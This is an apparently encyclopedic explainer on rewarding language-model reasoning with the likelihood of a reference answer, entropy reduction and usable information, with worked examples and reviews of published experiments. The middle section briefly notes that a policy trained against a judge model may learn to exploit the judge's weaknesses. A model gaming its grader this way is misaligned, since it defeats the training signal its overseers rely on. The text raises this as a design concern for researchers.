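# Reference-answer likelihood and information gain as rewards for reasoning

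## Grading reasoning without an answer checker

Reference-likelihood rewards are training signals for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model reasons about a question that has a known reference answer, and the reward measures how probable that reasoning makes the reference answer. Training makes reasoning that raises this probability more common. A related family, information-gain rewards, borrows from information theory and rewards a piece of reasoning for reducing uncertainty about the answer. Neither family needs a program or a judge to decide whether the model's answer is right, which matters because for many questions nobody knows how to write such a program.

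The *reference answer*, $a^*$, is the answer, proof or text that a data set supplies for a question $q$. The *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, $z$, is the text a model writes before its answer, and a *step* is one segment of it, such as a sentence or a line. The *policy* is the model being trained, which writes the trace. The *scorer* is the model that assigns a probability to the reference answer; it may be the policy, a copy of it or another model. A *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether a model's answer is correct.

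### Scoring an answer the model did not write

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To generate text, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

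$$p(a^* \mid q, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{|a^*|} p(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the scorer's distribution, $|a^*|$ is the number of tokens in the reference answer, $a^*_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $a^*_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it.

The trainer can compute this product without having the model write the answer. It can join the question, trace and reference answer into one text and run the scorer over it once. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, uses a mask to limit each position to the text before it, so a single pass gives a next-token distribution at every position. At each position in the answer, the trainer looks up the probability of the token that actually follows, even if the model would have preferred another. This is called *teacher forcing*. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, defines it as always taking the context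 from the data rather than from the model's own output.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used teacher forcing to measure how much of 200 books various models had memorised. Earlier work on the same measure had generated each passage token by token, but they noticed that one pass over the finished text gives the same number with less computation. If a passage has probability 0.1%, about one attempt in a thousand will reproduce it exactly, provided the attempts sample from the distribution that produced the score. That condition matters because software that samples only from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step gives probability zero to any passage containing a token outside those 40.

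For example, the question "Solve $5x - 3 = 5$" has the reference answer 8/5, which a scorer might split into the tokens "8", "/" and "5". One trace adds 3 to both sides and gets $5x = 8$, while another subtracts 3 by mistake and gets $5x = 2$. The token probabilities below are invented, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

| Quantity | After the sound trace | After the faulty trace |
|---|---|---|
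| Probabilities of the three tokens | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Probability of the answer (their product) | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Log-probability (natural logarithm) | −1.02 | −3.91 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.34 | −1.30 |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 3.68 |

*Log-probability* is the logarithm of the product, which equals the sum of the tokens' logarithms. It is never positive, and values nearer zero mean a more probable answer. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token:

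$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|a^*|}\log p(a^* \mid q, z)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1.41 means that the scorer's uncertainty at each token was, on average, the same as in a choice among 1.41 equally likely candidates, and a lower perplexity is better.

The choice among these measures hardly matters for a three-token answer, where all of them favour the sound trace, but it matters a good deal for long answers. Cooper and colleagues consider a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 0.9. The whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%, and at 100 tokens this drops to about 0.0027%. Over the same change in length, the log-probability doubles from −5.3 to −10.5, and the perplexity stays at 1.11. A reward based on raw probability is therefore close to zero for a page-long answer, even when the scorer predicts it well.

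### Reinforcement learning on traces

The obvious use for a reference answer is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the answer directly from the question but doesn't explicitly teach it how to reach it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that raw training data seldom contain the reasoning behind an answer, so there is usually no reasoning trace to imitate. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model write its own traces. For each question, the model samples several traces, each followed by an answer $a$. The trainer gives each attempt a reward, compares it with the others, and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more probable.

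The rule for the adjustment is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,a) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\Big[\big(R(z,a) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid q)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(z,a \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy writes trace $z$ and answer $a$ in reply to question $q$. $J(\theta)$ is the average reward that training tries to increase. Each $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over questions from the data set $D$ and over the policy's own attempts, estimated in practice from a handful of samples. $R(z,a)$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,a \mid q)$ is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make this attempt more probable. Training moves the weights in that direction if the attempt's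 reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

The formula comes from differentiating the average reward, $\sum_{z,a} \pi_\theta(z,a \mid q)\,R(z,a)$, and using the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies the gradient. Nobody has to differentiate the grader, and so a program that prints "pass" or "fail" will do. (If the reward is itself a probability under the policy, it does depend on $\theta$, and the gradient acquires a further term that trains the policy on the reference answer directly.)

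Subtracting a baseline $b$ removes the part of the reward that all attempts share. If every reward lay between 90 and 100, then without a baseline every sampled attempt, good or bad, would get a large push upwards, and only the small differences between pushes would separate good attempts from bad. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the attempt it applies to, because the probabilities of all possible attempts sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. One common choice is the leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other attempts at the same question. With four attempts and rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the successful one has a baseline of 0 and an *advantage* (reward minus baseline) of 1, while each failure has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides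 by the group's standard deviation. Under either scheme, the model learns nothing when all four attempts get the same reward, as usually happens on hard questions with pass-or-fail rewards.

So far the reward has been an *outcome reward*, a single number shared by every step in the attempt. A trace with nine good steps and a slip in the tenth gets the same zero as a trace of pure nonsense. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a paper on models that use external tools, criticizes outcome-only rewards as sparse and as a weak constraint on intermediate reasoning. A *step reward* gives each segment its own number, but people who can annotate reasoning line by line are expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes how Math-Shepherd avoids the need for annotators. It stops the trace after a given step, samples a number of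 continuations, and credits the step with the fraction that reach the reference answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step four and two of eight after step five, step five looks like the mistake. This requires generating a batch of full continuations for every step and checking whether each one reaches the reference answer.

### Where verifiers run out

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a verifier supplies the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which openly documents a training recipe, introduced the term. The method keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model, a network trained on people's preferences, with a function that checks correctness. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach famous. During its training, a program extracts the final answer, compares it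 with the reference and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The method suits fields where checking is mechanical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics with symbolic algebra software, code with unit tests, formal logic with proof checkers, factual questions with database lookup, and games. Verifiers in these fields can accept incorrect solutions or reject correct ones, but the guide mentions only the first kind of failure. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second in a footnote to *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The answers 8/5, 1.6 and the typeset fraction are all equal, but a program that compares strings will accept only one of them. In mathematics, a programmer can fix this with rules for equivalence, but such rules fail in other fields.

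Suppose a law question asks whether a tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken. The reference answer is "No, unless she has given written notice and a reasonable time for repair." The model answers, "Yes, once she has told the landlord in writing and given him time to fix it." Both answers state the same rule, but they open with opposite words and share few others, so string comparison will not match them, and nobody has written equivalence rules for tenancy law. The usual workaround is to have another language model judge whether the answers agree. Zhou and colleagues object that training then depends on a strong judge, that the policy may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and that the judge takes up memory throughout the run. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes a softer check, which uses the policy's own probability of writing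 the reference answer after reading the answer it produced.

Answer checkers fail on proofs for a different reason. Every attempted proof that the square root of 2 is irrational ends with the same conclusion, which the question already supplied, so a grader has to judge the reasoning that leads to it. Proof assistants such as Lean can check every inference if the proof is written in their formal language, and Yang and colleagues rank this among the strongest signals available. They add that acceptance by Lean does not show that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, and that a timeout does not disprove anything. Most proofs in textbooks and data sets, however, are written in ordinary prose, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues classify the proof portion of NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, as a task without a verifier.

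The difficulty is more basic for the next chapter of a novel, because there is no fact for a verifier to check. Many continuations would be acceptable, and some would be better than the author's. A trained judge can rank them by quality, but its scores only approximate readers' preferences and are unreliable wherever that approximation is poor.

### Probability in place of a verdict

In all three cases, the data set holds a reference answer, whether the lawyer's answer, the textbook's proof or the novelist's chapter. Reference-likelihood rewards use that text without grading a generated answer. RLVR checks whether the generated answer is right, while the new reward measures how probable the reasoning makes the reference answer. The policy writes a reasoning trace and stops. The trainer then appends the reference answer, runs the scorer over the result with teacher forcing, and reads off the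 answer's probability, its logarithm or some rescaled version. VeriFree, the version by Zhou and colleagues, uses the plain probability. The policy doesn't need to produce an answer during training, which saves the compute needed to sample one.

For the earlier problem, $5x - 3 = 5$, four traces might give the reference answer probabilities of 0.36, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.04. If the policy sampled one answer after each trace and a verifier accepted only the string "8/5", all four attempts would fail 54% of the time, and every advantage would then be zero. With the probabilities themselves as rewards, the leave-one-out advantages are about 0.31, −0.15, −0.04 and −0.12, so the best trace is always reinforced. A single step can be rewarded in the same way, using the log probability of the reference answer after the step minus its log probability before the step. This difference is called the *likelihood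 gain*.

However, the scorer measures the probability of one particular wording. After a flawless trace that ends with "so $x$ = 1.6", the string "8/5" may have almost no probability. The tenant's case is worse, because a trace that leads naturally to "Yes, once she has told the landlord" makes an answer beginning with "No" unlikely, even though both answers state the same law. A verifier with good equivalence rules would have passed both traces. The probability is also no more reliable than the scorer, which is awkward when the scorer is the model whose reasoning is being rewarded.

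Papers call these methods "verifier-free" because they don't judge whether a produced answer is correct. The term can mislead, since the methods still need reference answers to compute a score. *DARL* (2026), a paper on encouraging varied answers, describes verifier-free rewards as estimated "without external supervision", but defines them as the model's confidence in the reference answer, which is external supervision by any ordinary reading. Yang and colleagues more carefully note that a method which needs a separately written answer for every task stays close to supervising each task by hand, even if the scoring is automatic.

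Some methods use no reference answer. They reward the policy for being confident, or for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. Entropy reduction, the fall in the scorer's uncertainty over all answers, also ignores which answer is right. Kwiatkowski and colleagues review these methods and conclude that such rewards generally cannot beat rewards tied to true correctness unless the model already has good coverage of the correct answers. A reference answer adds information that the policy lacks, and its cost depends on the task. Someone has to pay an expert to write the tenancy answer, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that any continuation already in the data can serve as $a^*$. By that reasoning, every chapter of a published novel after the first can be used as a reference.

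## What it means for a step to add information about the answer

Papers on reasoning use the phrase "adds information about the answer" for at least three quantities, and a step can do well on one and badly on another. The phrase seems natural when reading a step makes the reference answer more probable. Below, $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the steps of a trace, $s_{\le k}$ is the trace through step $k$, $s_{<k}$ is the trace before step $k$, and $p$ is the scorer's distribution as before. Logarithms are now to base 2, so the unit is the bit, and a gain of one bit means that a probability has doubled.

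### Three quantities

The likelihood gain, already introduced, concerns one question, one trace and one answer. For step $k$ it is

$$g_k = \log p(a^* \mid q, s_{\le k}) - \log p(a^* \mid q, s_{<k})$$

*Entropy reduction* is a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the scorer spreads its probability over the candidate answers. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. With $H_k$ for the entropy after step $k$,

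$$H_k = -\sum_a p(a \mid q, s_{\le k}) \log p(a \mid q, s_{\le k}), \qquad \Delta H_k = H_{k-1} - H_k$$

Entropy can also be measured on live questions, because it needs no reference answer. *Think or Not?* (2025) describes a rule that stops a model's reasoning once entropy is low enough. The rule halved the number of tokens that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, used on six benchmarks, with slightly higher average accuracy. However, measuring entropy requires a list of candidate answers, which multiple-choice questions provide but free-text questions do not. In free text, a scorer split evenly between the equivalent answers "8/5" and "1.6" has a full bit of entropy.

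*Conditional mutual information* is an average over questions, traces and answers:

$$I(A; S_k \mid Q, S_{<k}) = H(A \mid Q, S_{<k}) - H(A \mid Q, S_{\le k})$$

The capital letters stand for things that vary from case to case. The entropies are averages under the true probabilities $P$, not the scorer's. $P$ is how often an answer is right among all cases that look the same so far. Conditional mutual information is never negative. It describes a whole population of traces and is not defined for a single step in a single trace.

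Papers often define one of these quantities and measure another. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, defines the usefulness of a trace as conditional mutual information but measures the scorer's mean entropy over the tokens of the reference answer. The choice affected the findings. Entropy fell steadily over traces that ended in a correct answer, and on the harder subjects it stayed flat or rose over traces that ended in a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the reference answer levelled off in both groups and did not consistently separate them. The two groups contain different problems, so difficulty may explain part of the contrast in entropy. The sign of a published formula also needs checking, since *Think or Not?* prints its gain for the correct answer with the sign reversed, which makes a helpful step negative.

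Likelihood gains add up to the total gain of the trace, because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = \log p(a^* \mid q, z) - \log p(a^* \mid q)$$

The total therefore does not depend on where the trainer cuts the trace into steps, and any bits lost in a detour offset bits gained elsewhere. Suppose the probability of the reference answer goes from 0.2 to 0.8, back to 0.2 and up to 0.8 again. The gains are +2, −2 and +2 bits, which sum to the 2 bits between start and finish. A trainer who discarded negative gains would credit the same trace with 4 bits, and so would reward the policy for going back and forth. Entropy reductions and the conditional mutual informations of successive steps add up in the same way.

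### Why good evidence can lower the likelihood

Suppose an agent is investigating which of four suppliers, A to D, shipped a faulty part, and A shipped it. The scorer initially gives the suppliers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. After the agent reads a delivery log, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.85, 0.03 and 0.02.

Entropy has fallen from about 1.72 to 0.80 bits, and the log-probability of A has dropped from −1.32 to −3.32, a likelihood gain of −2 bits. A reward for entropy reduction would encourage the agent to read the log, but a reward for likelihood gain would discourage it.

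The log may still have been good evidence. If the scorer's probabilities are the true ones, then out of 100 investigations that reach this point, B is guilty in 85, A in 10, C in 3 and D in 2. The corresponding gains are +1.09, −2, −1.74 and −2.32 bits, which average +0.63. Even with a perfect scorer and genuine evidence, some gains will therefore be negative by chance, as this one was.

The average gain of 0.63 bits still differs from the entropy reduction of 0.93. The two agree only after a further average, over everything the log might have shown. Suppose it shows a delivery from B 40% of the time and no such delivery otherwise:

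| What the log shows | How often | Probabilities of A, B, C, D afterwards | Entropy reduction (bits) | Average likelihood gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery from B | 40% | 0.10, 0.85, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| No delivery from B | 60% | 0.60, 0.10, 0.147, 0.153 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Weighted average | | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The common value, 0.45 bits, is the conditional mutual information between the log and the culprit. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) prove more generally that, under the true probabilities, the average likelihood gain of a step equals its conditional mutual information with the answer. Their proof requires each state of the reasoning to contain everything in the state before it. This condition holds when the scorer sees the whole trace so far, but not when it sees only the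 latest line.

The identity for averages under a model's own distribution does not guarantee that a chain of thought will narrow that distribution in every case. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) state this identity correctly in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, but then conclude that conditioning on a relevant chain of thought "will always narrow the model's predictive distribution". On ProntoQA, a set of logic questions with two possible answers, *Think or Not?* reports that QwQ-32B's entropy rose over the early steps before it fell.

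Real scorers are not perfect either. Let $D_k$ be the scorer's error after step $k$, meaning the average of $\log P(A \mid Q, S_{\le k}) - \log p(A \mid Q, S_{\le k})$, which is zero for a perfect scorer and positive for any other. If the reference answers are correct, the definitions give

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = I(A; S_k \mid Q, S_{<k}) + D_{k-1} - D_k$$

On average, a step can raise the likelihood of the reference answer by adding information about the answer or by reducing the scorer's error.

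### Why reasoning alone adds no Shannon information

Unlike the delivery log, most steps in a mathematical trace come from the model itself, and their conditional mutual information with the answer, given the question, is exactly zero. The policy computes such a trace from the question, its weights and the random numbers used in sampling. The weights are the same for every question, and the random numbers are independent of the answer. A reader who already knows the true probability of each answer given the question therefore learns nothing more about the answer from the trace. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory which says that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else.

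*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the theorem to a model that sees a pupil's answer to an algebra problem and tries to identify the misconception behind it. As long as the model gets nothing more from the pupil, its chain of thought adds no information about the misconception, however long it is. *ResidualAuth* (2026) extends the proof to rounds of self-reflection and to any number of repeated samples.

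In mathematics the result looks absurd. The question "What is 17 × 24?" fixes the answer, 408, so the true probability of 408 is already 1 and no uncertainty remains. Yet a scorer might give 408 a probability of 0.05 after the question and 0.9 after the line "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68", a likelihood gain of about 4.2 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) raises a similar puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so it is unclear where the information in the trained program came from.

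In the formula above, the mutual information term is zero, so the whole 4.2-bit gain comes from a fall in the scorer's error. The line about 340 and 68 contains part of a calculation that the scorer could not reliably do without written intermediate steps.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. By Shannon's measure it says as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text would, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Real readers cannot. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that the reader may use, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average log-loss that any model in the family can achieve:

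$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](A)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](A)$ is the probability model $f$ gives the answer after reading $X$, and $\varnothing$ means it reads nothing. The difference, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, is the *usable information* in $X$. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a realistic family, decrypting the message can raise usable information from almost nothing to a lot. Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require the family to include the option of ignoring the input.

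For a step in a trace, the relevant amount is what it adds to the text before it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the conditional version:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S_k \to A \mid Q, S_{<k}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid Q, S_{<k}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid Q, S_{\le k})$$

In a study of what the internal layers of language models reveal about grammar, researchers trained one small classifier on a baseline plus the new material and another on the baseline alone. Scoring the new material by itself would have penalised it for lacking information the baseline already supplied. A scorer should likewise read a step together with everything before it.

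In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) score each example by the log-probability of the true label with the input minus its log-probability without the input. The average of these scores is the usable information, though individual scores can be negative. If the label is the reference answer and the input is a step, the score is nearly the likelihood gain. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune one model to predict with the input and another to predict without it, whereas a reward usually comes from a single scorer trained for neither task. If some kind of step regularly misleads that scorer, its average gain will be negative, whereas a model trained on such steps would have learned to ignore them.

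Because usable information depends on the model that reads it, two scoring models can give the same step different values. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the values that different models gave to the same individual examples. The correlations between models were above 0.8 on a data set about whether one sentence implies another, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on one about whether a sentence is grammatical. Some of the most negative values in the grammar set belonged to mislabeled sentences, so a wrong reference answer may also cause a negative gain.

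Xu and colleagues describe their measure as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing makes existing information easier to use but does not create any. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly separates a global limit on information from the part that a finite procedure can extract. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and usable information is a different quantity that does not obey it.

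The distinction changes how one should read Ton and colleagues, who present their measure as conditional mutual information. In one of their experiments, the prompt gives a model two integers, $x$ and $y$, and asks for $3x$, then $2y$, then $3x + 2y$. The integers fix the final answer, and under the condition in their proof, every later state contains them, so the true conditional mutual information is zero at every step. The gains of 0.67 and 0.24 that they measured at the first two steps must therefore be usable information, reflecting what their scorer, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, could not compute on its own.

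A search result can add new information in Shannon's sense, because the policy's query returns text that neither the question nor the weights determined. In the classroom of *Probe Before You Preach*, the equivalent is a new response from the pupil. Such text can reduce uncertainty even for a reader with unlimited computing power, provided it bears on something the question left open. A search result that the policy made up does not qualify. The scorer must also be able to use the text, so a delivery log in a format it cannot parse will produce no likelihood gain. The likelihood gain alone cannot show whether a step helped through computation or through new information, since a multiplication and a lookup can both produce a gain of four bits. This matters for rewards on agents' turns, many of which are lookups.

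### Four steps toward one answer

One example is the question "What remainder does $7^{100}$ leave on division by 5?" The reference answer is 1, because 100 is a multiple of 4 and the remainders of successive powers of 7 cycle through 2, 4, 3, 1. The table shows four possible opening steps, with invented probabilities for a scorer that starts with 0.2 on each of the five possible remainders.

| Opening step | True? | Probability of "1" afterwards | Likelihood gain (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) |
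|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We want the remainder of $7^{100}$ on division by 5." | Yes | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "100 is a multiple of 4." | Yes | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "The remainder is not 0, since 5 divides no power of 7." | Yes | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| "7 leaves remainder 1, so all its powers do." | No | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

All four steps have zero conditional mutual information with the answer, because the question already determines it. The only false step scores highest of the four on both likelihood gain and entropy reduction.

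**A restated premise** usually gains nothing, which is the right score for padding. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) scores steps by a similar gain, and in tests with planted errors, the score correlated at 0.68 with the presence of a paraphrased repeat. Some restatements do help a scorer with limited ability. Rewriting the problem as "What is the last digit of $7^{100}$?" adds no new fact, but the scorer may handle questions about last digits better.

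A correct lemma gets credit only when the scorer can use it to predict the answer, so the credit depends on the order of the steps. If "100 is a multiple of 4" comes first, it gets no credit. The cycle of remainders then raises the probability of "1" from 0.2 to, say, 0.9 and gets all 2.17 bits. If the cycle comes first, it gets 0.32 bits for excluding 0, and the remark about 100 gets the other 1.85. The mathematics and the total gain are the same in either order. A step's gain therefore measures what it adds at its place in the trace, which may be very different from how much the proof depends on it.

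Ruling out a wrong answer adds more information when the scorer had given that answer a higher probability. If the wrong answer had probability $r$, and eliminating it scales up the other answers in proportion, the reference answer gains $-\log_2(1 - r)$ bits. That is 0.32 bits for $r = 0.2$ and almost nothing when $r$ is close to 0. Suppose instead that the scorer initially gives 80% probability to a remainder of 0 and 5% to each of the four alternatives. Correctly ruling out 0 would raise the probability of the reference answer, "1", from 0.05 to 0.25, a gain of 2.32 bits, but it would also raise entropy from 1.12 to 2 bits. A reward for entropy reduction would therefore penalize the policy for correcting a confident mistake.

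Ton and colleagues give exploration less credit. In their formal account, a model that tries an unproductive path returns to exactly the state it left, so the detour has "zero or negative" information gain. Conditional mutual information cannot be negative, though a single likelihood gain can be. Returning to the old state also conflicts with their requirement that each state contain everything before it. In an actual trace, the failed attempt remains in the text, and the scorer can use it to discount the hypothesis that failed.

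**A false step that points to the right answer** is the hardest of the four cases. The claim in the table is wrong, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, but the remainder it leads to is right. Prasad and colleagues give a less artificial example. Asked what keeps the Moon in orbit around the Earth, a model wrote that gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the Moon to orbit the Earth. They mark the inference as incorrect because it needs the premise that the Moon orbits the Earth, which was never established in the trace. But the inference leads directly to the expected answer, "Earth's gravity".

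Ton and colleagues expect a wrong step to contribute nothing, even when the final answer is right, because they assume that once the model attempts an operation it never learned, everything it writes is uninformative about the answer. They therefore rule out lucky errors by assumption instead of detecting them. They also report that only 1.2% of their arithmetic samples combined a wrong step with a right answer. But those answers were large integers, which a mistaken calculation will seldom produce by accident, so the figure is weak evidence about questions with four options. Averaging does not always remove the problem either. If mistakes lead to the right answer no more often than chance, a well-trained scorer will learn to give them no weight. But if a policy guesses well and then invents reasons for its guess, those reasons are usable information about the answer, even on average.

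### Progress and correctness

A step is correct if it follows from the question and the steps before it, and the final answer does not come into that definition. Each of the information measures refers to the answer, so each can depart from correctness in both directions:

| Measure | What progress means | A correct step that makes none | An incorrect step that makes some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gain | This scorer gives this reference answer more probability | A lemma whose use comes later | A false claim that leads to the reference answer |
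| Entropy reduction | The scorer settles on fewer answers | The refutation of an answer that the scorer favoured | A false claim that makes the scorer sure of any answer, right or wrong |
| Conditional mutual information | The true odds become sharper, on average | Any deduction from the question alone | A reading from a thermometer that is always three degrees too high |
| Usable information | The best model in the family predicts better, on average | A restatement that the family does not need | Invented reasons for a good guess |

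Prasad and colleagues respond by scoring correctness and informativeness separately. For correctness, they use a natural-language inference model to estimate whether the premises within a step entail its conclusion, and whether that conclusion contradicts anything earlier. For informativeness, they measure how much the step raises the log-probability of the answer the reasoning model predicted, so their method needs no reference answer. A step that leads efficiently to a wrong answer therefore scores high on informativeness, and only the correctness score can penalize it. They rate a trace by its worst step on each measure.

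Ton and colleagues use information gain alone, on the premise that every correct step should help to predict the right answer. It is reasonable to expect a sound and complete solution to help overall if the scorer can follow the argument, but some correct steps, such as the remark about 100, do not help. Conversely, a step that helps is more likely to be correct when there are many possible answers. Careless errors in long arithmetic nearly always lead away from the reference answer, while on a yes-or-no question about half of them may lead to it.

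## Whether information gain identifies faulty steps

If correct steps help to predict the right answer, information gain should stop where a mistake occurs. Several groups have tested this idea on finished traces, using the gain for diagnosis rather than as a reward. But "gain detects bad reasoning" can mean that traces with more gain more often end in a correct answer, that the gain stops at the first error, or that any step with a positive gain is valid. These claims need different evidence, because a score could predict final answers well and still fail to locate the faulty step.

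### A task as a chain of operations

Ton and colleagues treat a problem as an initial state and a sequence of operations. In "$z = 2(u + v)$, $u = 12$, $v = 13$", the initial state is the two values, the first operation adds them, and the second doubles the sum. *Primitive* operations, such as addition, can be combined to produce all the others. An operation is *unidentifiable* for a model if no combination of the operations in the model's training data produces it. Whether an operation is unidentifiable can depend on the input, since a model that can add two-digit numbers may fail to add ten-digit ones.

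The theory rests on two assumptions. A model that meets an unidentifiable operation carries out some other operation that it did learn, and the output of this substitute adds nothing about the correct answer. If operation $k$ is the first unidentifiable one, it follows that

$$I(A; S_j \mid Q, S_{<j}) = 0 \quad \text{for all } j \ge k$$

The gain should therefore fall to zero at the failed step and stay there until the end of the trace. Under the assumptions, a positive gain shows that the model can perform the operation, but not that it performed it correctly this time. A zero gain may come from a failed step or from one that only restates a premise. Information gain also cannot reveal a second error later in the trace, because every step after the first failure already has zero gain.

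To estimate the gain, Ton and colleagues fine-tune a separate language model, the *supervisor*, to predict the correct answer from an unfinished trace. They cut each trace after every step and attach the reference answer to each piece, so a trace of three steps gives four training examples, including one with the question alone. The attached answer is correct even if the trace is not. On new traces, the gain of a step is the fall in the supervisor's loss per answer token:

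$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\Big[\log p_{\text{sup}}(a^* \mid q, s_{\le k}) - \log p_{\text{sup}}(a^* \mid q, s_{<k})\Big]$$

If the steps are labelled by kind of operation, averaging over many traces gives the mean information gain for each kind. A single step is flagged as faulty if its gain is below a threshold chosen on separate data.

Because the supervisor trains on the model's own traces, it can learn to correct for a consistent mistake. If a model always made its sums 10 too large, the supervisor could learn to subtract 10, and the faulty step would still show substantial information gain.

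### Failures planted in advance

The only language model in the first test was the supervisor, GPT-2, a small early model. A program produced traces in which five integers pass through five operations, such as swapping neighbours or taking running totals, and it corrupted one operation. In four versions of the data, the corruption occurred at random in half of the traces, by shuffling the numbers or adding random amounts to them. In a fifth version, the third operation failed exactly when one of the numbers after step two exceeded 150.

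In every version, the average gain on failed traces was positive before the corrupted step and negative at it. The theorem predicts zero gain at that step when averaged over all traces, not just the failed ones. A supervisor that cannot distinguish corrupted steps from correct ones treats both as correct, which raises its loss on the failed traces and lowers it on the others.

Ton and colleagues compared the gain with two methods that rely on final answers. An *outcome reward model* is a classifier that reads a partial trace and estimates the probability that the model's final answer will be right, so a sharp fall marks a step as faulty. Math-Shepherd counts how many continuations from each step succeed. Both methods usually found the random failures but failed on those that followed the 150 rule. Once step two had produced a number above 150, the classifier could already predict a wrong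 final answer, so its probability fell one step too early. Math-Shepherd's continuations came from the same flawed process and failed wherever they started. The supervisor avoids this problem because it predicts the correct answer rather than the model's success. Step two was sound and brought the trace closer to the correct answer, regardless of what happened in later steps.

A second test used a real model, Llama-3-8B, on the exercise mentioned earlier, with $3x$, $2y$ and $3x + 2y$ on successive lines and integers below 100,000. The model was right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time on the three lines, and most failures involved one large number and one small one. The average information gain was 0.67 on the first line, 0.24 on the second and 0.027 on the third, correctly identifying the third as the faulty step. The outcome reward model's probability stayed at 0.24 after every line, apparently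 because the model's failures can be predicted from $x$ and $y$ alone. Only 5–7% of Math-Shepherd's continuations from the first two lines reached the right sum, and the method flagged 86% of the sound steps as faulty. Information gain flagged only 2% of the sound steps but missed about half of the faulty ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Math-Shepherd. Ton and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B to write the continuations, so that no method would have help from a stronger model. But the supervisor was a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on correct sums, whereas the model writing the continuations had no such training. A model better at addition would probably have continued correctly from the first two lines, and Math-Shepherd would then have located the failure at the third.

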